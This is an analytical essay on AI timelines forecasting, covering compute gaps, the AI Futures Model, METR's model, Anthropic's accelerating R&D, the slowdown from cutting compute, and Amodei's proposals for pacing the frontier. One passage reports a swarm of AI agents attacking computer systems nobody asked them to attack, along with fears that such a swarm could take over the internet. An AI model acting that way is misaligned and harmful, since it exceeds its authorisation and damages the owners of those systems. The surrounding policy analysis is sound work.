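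When the compute gap widens, the follower's capabilities grow more slowly than the leader's. Suppose two developers start level and share no methods, and the leader increases its compute fourfold a year while the follower increases its compute twofold. On a logarithmic scale the follower's compute grows half as fast, so its time horizon doubles half as often, and it needs six years to achieve what the leader achieves in three. After three years the compute gap is only eightfold, but the follower is three years behind, compared with 20 months for a constant tenfold gap. If the follower shared all the leader's methods, it would be only about a year behind after three years, but its lag would still keep growing.

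In the widest of Rhodium Group's projections, the compute gap between the United States and China grows from 12-fold in 2027 to 17-fold in 2030, which implies a much smaller difference in growth. If American compute grew fourfold a year, Chinese compute would grow about 3.6-fold. If the two countries shared no methods, Chinese time horizons would double every 7.6 months instead of every seven, and China's lag would increase from about 22 months to 27.

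Longer lead times could narrow gaps by slowing the largest developers first. Under Epoch AI's rule, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can complete its next expansion about a year sooner. This could help smaller American labs catch up. It would help Chinese developers less, because they are short of chips, which faster data center construction would not provide.

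## Two current models of automated AI research and what moves their dates

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that chips limit AI research, so in their model AI cannot speed up its own development by doing the researchers' work. Two other recent models include this speedup. The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. That model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, simplifies it to eight parameters.

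### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI project. Its inputs include a forecast of that project's compute and human workforce for each year. The project uses its compute to train models, run experiments and run the AIs that help with research. The project's effective compute determines how skilled the AIs are. Experiments and research labor together improve the software.

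The first stage covers the automation of coding and ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could do all of the project's coding with 5% of the project's compute, as productively as today's human coders would without AI. The December version estimates how much effective compute it takes to reach this stage's end by extending METR's time-horizon trend. By default, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The reasoning is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which means an infinite time horizon, and doublings that each took the same amount of effective compute would never reach it.

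The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets a project set up experiments faster, but a project with too few chips still has to wait for the experiments to run. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the project's best human researcher.

In the third stage AI does all the research, and its progress can feed on itself. Each doubling of software efficiency improves the AI's research taste by a factor of 2^m, but it also makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of 2^β. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take

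**2^(β/m − 1)**

times as long as the one before. Eli Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes progress 24% harder and taste only 19% better, so successive doublings of research speed take about 20% longer. In 38% of simulations they get shorter instead, which allows a very fast takeoff.

Compute growth can keep research accelerating even with the median values, because larger training runs also improve the AI's taste. By the same formula, compute growth of 2.6-fold a year is enough to sustain the acceleration until software efficiency is improving about 34-fold a year. The extra experiments this compute allows would raise that limit.

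Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year, and 43% within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### What moves its dates

The assumption about how time horizons grow affects the dates most. According to METR, changing how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo's settings gave about 2029, but switching to steady exponential growth moved the date to 2034. Steady growth with a doubling time of four months, close to the recent trend, gave 2030. The date also depends heavily on the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which nobody knows.

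Growth in compute has moved the dates much less so far. The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the time-horizon forecast it had made for *AI 2027*, using Lifland's median settings. The date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. With steady exponential growth, the old forecast had given September 2028, so the shift is between three and five years. The authors break down the five-year version:

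| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leader's compute and workforce | About 1 year |
| Software progress needs compute for experiments | About 1 year |

The largest change corrected the old forecast's mistaken implicit assumption that software improvements would not get harder to find. Under that assumption, AI that doubled research speed would double the growth of software efficiency forever. The old forecast also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before full coding automation, partly because of a bug.

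Slower growth in compute accounts for at most one of the five years, because that year also includes the effect of slower hiring. That figure can't be compared fairly with the 21-year range for time horizons, because the AI Futures Project lowered its compute forecast only slightly, and a severe slowdown could matter much more. The forecast already assumes that growth in compute and hiring will slow over time, which the AI Futures Project gives as one reason the late end of its distribution is so long.

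### The latest dates

The dates have since moved earlier again, for two reasons unrelated to the leader's compute. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

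A mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier still. The AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers).

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the excess of this speed-up multiplier over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. Each additional month in the doubling time would delay the date by about four months.

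It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up work today. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high.

In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is little evidence about compute, because the full model uses the same compute forecast whichever method sets the required capability. The third forecaster on the update noted that nobody had revised that forecast since December, although he had come to expect more investment in AI.

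The authors now state that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The real dates would be later if a government restricted AI research or a leader chose to slow down.

### METR's simpler model

METR's model treats coding and research taste as one kind of work and does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

**growth rate of S = constant × (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β**

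**f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S / E)))**

S is software efficiency, L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention, which effectively doubles research labor. At 99%, research labor is effectively multiplied by 100. The share never reaches 100%, so people always limit the speed of research. METR chose this and two other assumptions to be conservative.

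The second equation makes automation an S-shaped curve. The parameter v describes how quickly more capable AI leads to more automation.

| Quantity | METR's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5× a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | 4.5 to 67 times as much |
| Labor's weight in research, α / (α + ζ) | 12% to 35% |
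| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× a year, falling to 1.25× by 2058 |

These are educated guesses, partly drawn from other models. METR ran the model with many combinations of them and found a median date for 99% automation of late 2032, though another passage gives mid-2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The results closely match those of the much more complicated AI Futures Model, but this is mild evidence at best, because the simpler model takes its structure and its compute forecast for later years from that model.

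Diminishing returns and the speed of automation affect the date most. With β at 0.9, for example, 99% automation arrives in 2034. Labor's weight matters little, because automation and compute growth both increase research output rapidly.

### Lower compute growth in METR's model

METR's sensitivity analysis varies the constants but leaves the compute forecast unchanged. Solving the equations with each constant at the middle of its range shows how much that forecast matters:

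| Growth of the leader's compute | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4× a year until 2029, then as METR assumes | Mid-2031 |
| 2.6× a year throughout | Early 2032 |
| As METR assumes | Start of 2033 |
| 2× a year until 2029, then as METR assumes | Early 2034 |
| Half METR's logarithmic growth rate throughout | About 2040 |

Halving compute growth delays 99% automation by about seven years, a longer delay than any change in METR's own sensitivity analysis produces. Compute enters the model through both training and experiments, and slower software improvement also delays automation. The result resembles Whitfill and colleagues' finding that halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons, even though METR's model includes AI labor. AI labor doesn't make up for the missing compute because the AIs themselves become capable more slowly.

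Growth of 2× instead of 2.6× a year until 2029 delays the projected date by a little over a year. The slowdown that METR assumes after 2029 delays it by about 11 months, similar to the delay that the AI Futures Project found when it lowered its forecasts for compute and labor.

The fastest case roughly matches the recent growth of OpenAI's total compute. If a leading lab's R&D compute grew that fast until 2029, METR's model would give a date more than a year and a half earlier.

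METR thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or developers deliberately slow down. Its description of a wall includes compute and labor growth slowing around 2030 and a lack of new methods worth spending resources on. The 2040 date fits that exception, but it requires the slowdown to begin in 2026, when spending was still rising quickly.

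### What METR found at Anthropic

By autumn 2026 there was direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at one leading lab. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

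METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

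Including unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added them, and that one could have read the public scores as a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in pace.

Progress had already sped up in the earlier period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Combined, the two accelerations would make progress nearly four times as fast as in 2022 to 2024, though they were measured on different versions of the index.

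METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

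#### How much of the acceleration is due to compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's own share is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more chips so that they could test more ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

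**labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

If AI doubles effective labor and Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, research goes twice as fast. Doubling labor alone would make research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI labor by itself provides 46% of the increase.

Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data that it could not publish. But Anthropic's compute spending roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which makes the inference plausible. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the whole increase.

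The disagreement matters for compute gaps because, if Tadepalli is right, AI assistants make chips for experiments more valuable, and a rival cannot get the same acceleration from good assistants alone. By this formula, a rival with equally good assistants but a tenth of the R&D compute would do research at about 35% of the leader's speed.

#### Which inputs the finding changes

In the AI Futures Model, the finding affects estimates of how much AI speeds up research today and how fast that speed-up is growing. If AI provided 80% of a doubling through labor alone, Tadepalli's formula implies that researchers were nearly three times as productive. If half the increase came from additional chips, they were only about twice as productive. In the three-number version of the uplift method, this difference moves the date of the Automated Coder by about four months, assuming that AI speeds up coding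 as much as other research.

METR's simpler model needs a larger correction. With its constants set to the middle of their ranges, software efficiency growth slows during 2026, from fivefold a year in January to about 4.4-fold by October, because diminishing returns outweigh the growth in AI labor. But METR's assessment found a marked acceleration.

The simplest correction is to raise the growth of software efficiency. METR's model started with training compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grew 13-fold. If that was the old pace and training compute did not speed up, software efficiency would have to grow about 65-fold a year to double the pace of capability gains. This assumes, as the AI Futures Model does, that each point on the capability index always takes the same multiple of effective compute. But in METR's equations, a jump to that rate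 in late 2026 brings 99% automation forward by only about a year, to around the start of 2032, because diminishing returns soon slow software growth again.

The date moves much further if the acceleration means diminishing returns are weaker than METR assumed. With β at 0.3, the bottom of its range, 99% automation arrives in early 2030 even without the jump. A year of benchmark scores isn't enough to distinguish a temporary jump from weaker diminishing returns. If Anthropic's models are still improving at the new pace in late 2027, the temporary-jump explanation will be hard to defend.

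Some forecasters expect automation sooner than either model predicts. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research Claude does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, whereas under METR's S-shaped curve the last few percent are slow to automate.

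### No rival in either model

Both models have a single developer with one supply of compute, and no rival labs or countries. They give the date when that developer reaches a milestone, but not how far others would lag behind. Lower compute in either model therefore represents a leader with less compute. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 version simulates the leader's training runs explicitly, partly to study policies that restrict compute, and the project has used it to test a tenfold cut in compute.

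Under METR's equations, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and immediate access to all the leader's software would reach 50% automation roughly a year after the leader and 99% roughly 17 months after. The lag grows because compute and software both improve more slowly in the 2030s, so the same tenfold compute gap takes longer to make up.

Immediate sharing is becoming less realistic. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so the real lag would probably exceed these figures.

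## What a tenfold cut in compute does to takeoff

If a leading AI lab lost 90% of its R&D compute during takeoff, the rest of takeoff would last about six times as long, according to a 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. A cut two years before coding is automated would slow progress about fivefold. The estimate assumes that the lab cuts experiments, automated researchers and training runs in equal proportion.

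The factor of six means that, after reaching a certain milestone, a lab would take six times as long to reach the next one with a tenth of its chips as it would with all of them. In both cases, the lab's compute and workforce stop growing when it reaches the first milestone.

The estimate therefore leaves out the effect of stopping compute growth, which is large by itself. In a separate run of the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 increased the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 16 months to about four years. A lab that lost nine-tenths of its chips and never got more would be slower than a lab whose compute kept growing by much more than a factor of six.

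### Why a sudden cut needs a different equation

Many takeoff models, including Davidson's and the first version of the AI Futures Model, calculate effective compute by multiplying two totals:

**effective compute = all training compute so far × present software efficiency**

This works well enough while both quantities grow smoothly, but it can't represent a sudden cut well. If the modeler divides past training compute by ten, the lab's effective compute falls tenfold overnight, as if it had deleted its best model. In reality the lab would still have that model and could keep training it and use it for research, so this method exaggerates the slowdown.

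The modeler could instead keep past compute fixed and cut only what the lab adds each year. Total compute then barely grows while software keeps improving, so capability grows almost as fast as software does, and the cut slows progress by about half or less. This understates the effect of the cut, because multiplying total compute by software efficiency applies every new method to all the training the lab has ever done. A lab that trained nothing for a year but found methods ten times as efficient would have ten times the effective compute, even though it had not used those methods to train anything.

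The AI Futures Project's solution is to count each operation at the software efficiency of the moment when the lab performs it:

**dE/dt = T × S**

E is effective compute, T is the training compute the lab uses per year, and S is software efficiency. A better method makes only later training more effective. When T falls tenfold, E doesn't drop, but it grows a tenth as fast.

The equation treats all of a lab's training as one continuous run. Labs sometimes restart training from scratch, for example to change a model's architecture, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips. So the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the estimate.

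### Deriving the slowdown

Software efficiency improves according to the same kind of equation as in the other models:

**growth rate of S = R / S^β**

R is research effort, which depends on experiments and on the number and quality of researchers. The exponent β again measures diminishing returns.

Right after the cut, effective compute (E) grows at a tenth of its former rate. Software progress slows less, so software (S) now grows faster than E. The growth rate of E is T × S / E, so it recovers as S / E rises, until E and S grow at the same rate. From then on, the rate of software progress determines how fast capability grows.

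To compare the two futures at the same level of capability, let N be the slowdown. With a tenth of its chips, the lab takes N times as long over each stretch of progress, so it does N/10 times as much training in that stretch. To reach the same effective compute, it needs software 10/N times as efficient as it would with all its chips.

Its research is slower for two reasons. The cut reduces research effort by some factor k. The lab has also used up more of the easy improvements, which makes the next one harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. Together these give

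**N = k × (10/N)^β**

and solving for N gives

**N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))**

With k = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or 6.3. At any given capability, the lab needs software 1.58 times as efficient as it would have needed with all its chips, so the next improvement is 1.58 times as hard to find. Multiplying 1.58 by the k of 4 gives 6.3.

If β is very large, software hardly improves, so the lab has to do the same training with a tenth of the chips, and N approaches 10. If β is close to zero, earlier discoveries don't make later ones harder, and the slowdown is k.

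The level of capability does not appear in the formula, so N is roughly the same throughout takeoff. In the simulations, with all parameters at their medians, N stayed between 5.2 and about 6 no matter when in takeoff the cut came.

With Eli Lifland's median β of 0.315, a sixfold slowdown corresponds to a k of about 5, and the interval of 3.5 to 8 corresponds to a k of 2.5 to 7.5. These conversions are rough because β is uncertain too. Most of the uncertainty in N comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Faster progress implies weaker diminishing returns, and so a smaller β and a smaller slowdown.

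The same reasoning applies to cuts of other sizes. If research effort depends on a constant power of compute, halving a lab's R&D compute would slow takeoff by a factor of about 1.7.

### Why the result is a multiple and not a fixed delay

A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute trails by a fixed time, about 10 months at the illustrative rates if methods are shared, because its compute keeps growing and eventually reaches the leader's current level. A lab with frozen compute never reaches that level. It moves through every stage more slowly by the same factor, so its delay is proportional to the length of takeoff. If takeoff with frozen compute would have lasted six months, a sixfold slowdown adds two and a half years. If it would have lasted two years, the same slowdown adds ten years.

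If the lab's compute instead started growing fourfold a year again right after the cut, it would be back at its old level in 20 months. Even if the lab had achieved nothing in the meantime, it could then carry on from where it had stopped, so it would lose at most 20 months. For a long takeoff, the depth of a cut matters less than whether compute can grow again afterwards.

A cap on the share of compute that labs use for research works more like the steady gap. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example the company starts at 64%, so the cap is roughly a fourfold cut. But if the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its compute for capabilities research would return to the earlier level in about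 a year.

The sixfold figure also assumes that the lab makes its own discoveries. If the cut hit only one lab, that lab could learn from its rivals and would slow down less. The cut would have to hit every leading developer to slow the first arrival by close to a factor of six.

### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing experiments

How far research effort falls after a cut depends partly on whether labor can replace experiments. Plentiful AI researchers might design better tests, stop unpromising ones early, or learn more from small ones. Or they might mostly wait for chips. Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula in which a single number, ρ, sets how well one input replaces the other. With equal weights it is

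**research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. With compute fixed, even infinitely many researchers could then speed up research only by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|). The table gives that maximum, along with the factor k by which research effort falls if experiments lose nine-tenths of their compute and labor stays the same:

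| ρ | Maximum speed-up from labor | k at today's labor | k with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 5.5 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 6× | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| −0.2 | 32× | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 0 | No maximum | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When ρ is negative, a compute cut slows progress more after AI has multiplied research labor, because chips are then the scarcer input. This may be why the AI Futures Project finds a smaller slowdown from a cut made two years before AI automates coding.

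The table omits the chips that automated researchers run on. If a cut removes nine-tenths of the researchers along with nine-tenths of the experiments, this formula gives a k of 10 for every value of ρ. The dispute over substitution therefore matters less when everything is cut equally than when only experiment compute is short. But if large numbers of researchers and experiments partly repeat one another's work, as Trammell argues, losing nine-tenths of them would give a k below 10.

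#### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI suggested that compute and research labor may well be complements. They gave the example of an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit any acceleration to about sixfold. Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress at least 30-fold.

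Some of his reasons concern the quality of the economic evidence. Studies of ρ typically look at settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labor by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, firms also find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

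Davidson also finds the low maximum speeds implausible. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could make software progress only six times as fast. He thinks they could do much better by optimizing every part of the process and running smaller experiments. This is an intuition, though he checked it in conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a skeptic could accept the low maximum.

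Existing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If so, takeoff could be fast despite a shortage of chips. But having smarter researchers does little to reduce the slowdown from a cut, because the formula for N compares the lab with and without its chips at the same capability, when the AIs doing its research are equally smart.

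Davidson's most interesting argument is that research depends on running experiments, rather than on chips themselves. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. A skeptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that these grow as the best models do. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. Yet software progress has not slowed, he says.

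That is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, in which only near-frontier experiments count. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a freeze, because the compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same decade.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably won't matter much early in a software-driven takeoff but could well stop it later. With ρ between −0.2 and 0, the curves separate clearly only after labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

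#### Two estimates from the labs themselves

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the trade-off between people and compute at AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose and compute became much cheaper over that period, so if labs can easily replace people with chips, they should have started using much more compute per employee.

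The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1 (σ = 1 is the same as ρ = 0). In the simplest version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, meaning labs readily replaced labor with compute. Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, by dividing each lab's research compute by its training compute, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers wouldn't help without more experiments.

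The contradiction arises because a unit of compute got cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Frontier models grew faster than compute prices fell. Labs were therefore shifting toward compute, which was getting cheaper by the first measure and more expensive by the second.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most labs and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest a very different ratio, because final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, though the two sources may define training differently.

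The first result is fragile as well. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. A σ below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell which.

It is also unclear what the near-frontier version would imply for a cut. If experiments must match the scale of the lab's existing best model, a tenth of the compute allows a tenth as many experiments, and k could be as high as 10. But if the lab's new training runs also shrink tenfold, its experiments can shrink with them, and the lab could run as many as before. The study cannot show which case is more realistic, because none of the labs went through such a cut.

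Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the effect more directly, from compute's share of research spending. They guess that this share is 59% to 75% at leading labs and use 67%. In a competitive market, that should mean that 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.67%. If that relationship holds for large changes, a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by a factor of 10^0.67, or 4.7. This is close to the k of about 5 implied by the AI Futures Project's median.

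The same number weakens the case for a takeoff driven by software alone. AI research accelerates by itself only if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Some of Ho and Whitfill's estimates exceed that threshold when every input grows. But if labor grows while compute stays fixed, research effort grows only a third as fast as labor, and all the estimates fall below the threshold. AI would still improve software, but each round of improvement would come more slowly than the last. In that case takeoff would take a long time even with compute frozen, and the tenfold cut would multiply that time.

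The inputs are uncertain too. Academic research helps the labs but is not counted in their spending, and the estimate assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. A spending share also describes only small changes from the present mix of people and chips, so applying it to a tenfold cut in compute is a large extrapolation.

#### What later evidence adds

Ho and Whitfill think researchers can learn little more from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest assigning researchers random compute budgets and comparing what they discover, which would measure k almost directly. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials. No results from such trials seem to have appeared by December 2026.

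Evidence from experiments on related questions is suggestive but mixed. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, a lab limited to small tests could overlook methods like it. Better data is another source of progress, but it is unclear whether a lab can get it without much compute. Although filtering text may need little compute, generating synthetic data takes a lot of chips.

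METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Anthropic was rapidly increasing its spending on compute at the time, so this is weak evidence about a shortage and gives Davidson little support. Tadepalli used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that implies a k of about 2.8.

Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much experiment compute would make research about 2.5 times as fast under present conditions. In its model, compute matters more later in takeoff, because no number of AI coders can raise research effort more than 15-fold without more experiments.

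The table shows the slowdown for each estimate, with two values of β:

| Basis for the estimate | k | Slowdown if β = 0.315 | Slowdown if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor fully replaces lost experiments | 1 | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| AI Futures Project's surveys, present conditions | 2.5 | 3.5× | 5.0× |
| Formula used by Tadepalli | 2.8 | 3.8× | 5.3× |
| Ho and Whitfill | 4.7 | 5.6× | 6.8× |
| Research effort falls as much as compute | 10 | 10× | 10× |

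Even in the first row, where the loss of experiments does no harm, takeoff takes 1.7 to 3.2 times as long. The lab still has only a tenth as much compute for training, and researchers need a training run to turn a new method into a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training compute as a separate bottleneck from the compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The debate about intelligence explosions has mostly concerned experiments, but a cut to all R&D compute would slow takeoff even if Davidson were right about experiments.

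## Using a compute lead to slow down

A leading developer can also delay transformative AI on purpose, without losing any chips. It can delay longer and still stay ahead if its followers are further behind. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants the United States to slow its frontier AI development and keep its export controls so that China does not take the lead during the delay.

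### Amodei's two essays

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

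The essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate with China. It also proposed that Washington withhold chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan reported. Washington restricted remote access two months later. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. The plan depends on the rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, which is described in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026).

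*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a US law based on five principles. One is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026). Another would block the training or release of more capable models until safety and security had improved to match, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

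Anthropic has taken some steps by itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

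### How much time these measures cost

The 14-day wait slows research only slightly at the present pace. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, so the AI help they get is two weeks older than it could be. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers twice as fast and that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. If the same were true for researchers, a 14-day wait would slow research by about 3%, or 11 days a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 12% to 17%, or about six to nine weeks a year. These figures may be too high, because AI speeds up coding more than other research and companies need some time to test a new model anyway.

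The wait would matter much more in a fast takeoff. If AI could build a better successor every week, a 14-day wait would more than halve the pace. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models after AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. That might be long enough to be useful, but it is longer than any recent estimate of China's lag, so the United States could hardly wait that long alone without losing its lead.

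The pretraining delay sets Anthropic back more than the 14-day wait. At the illustrative rates used earlier, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.37 in six weeks. Losing that time is like paying 37% more for training, and it would shrink a tenfold advantage to about 7.3-fold. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, which is one argument for having evaluators inside the company.

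Limits on capability also need a good measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning probably caused much of the recent acceleration. A company could stop at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models far better at long tasks.

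#### Ordinary safety rules

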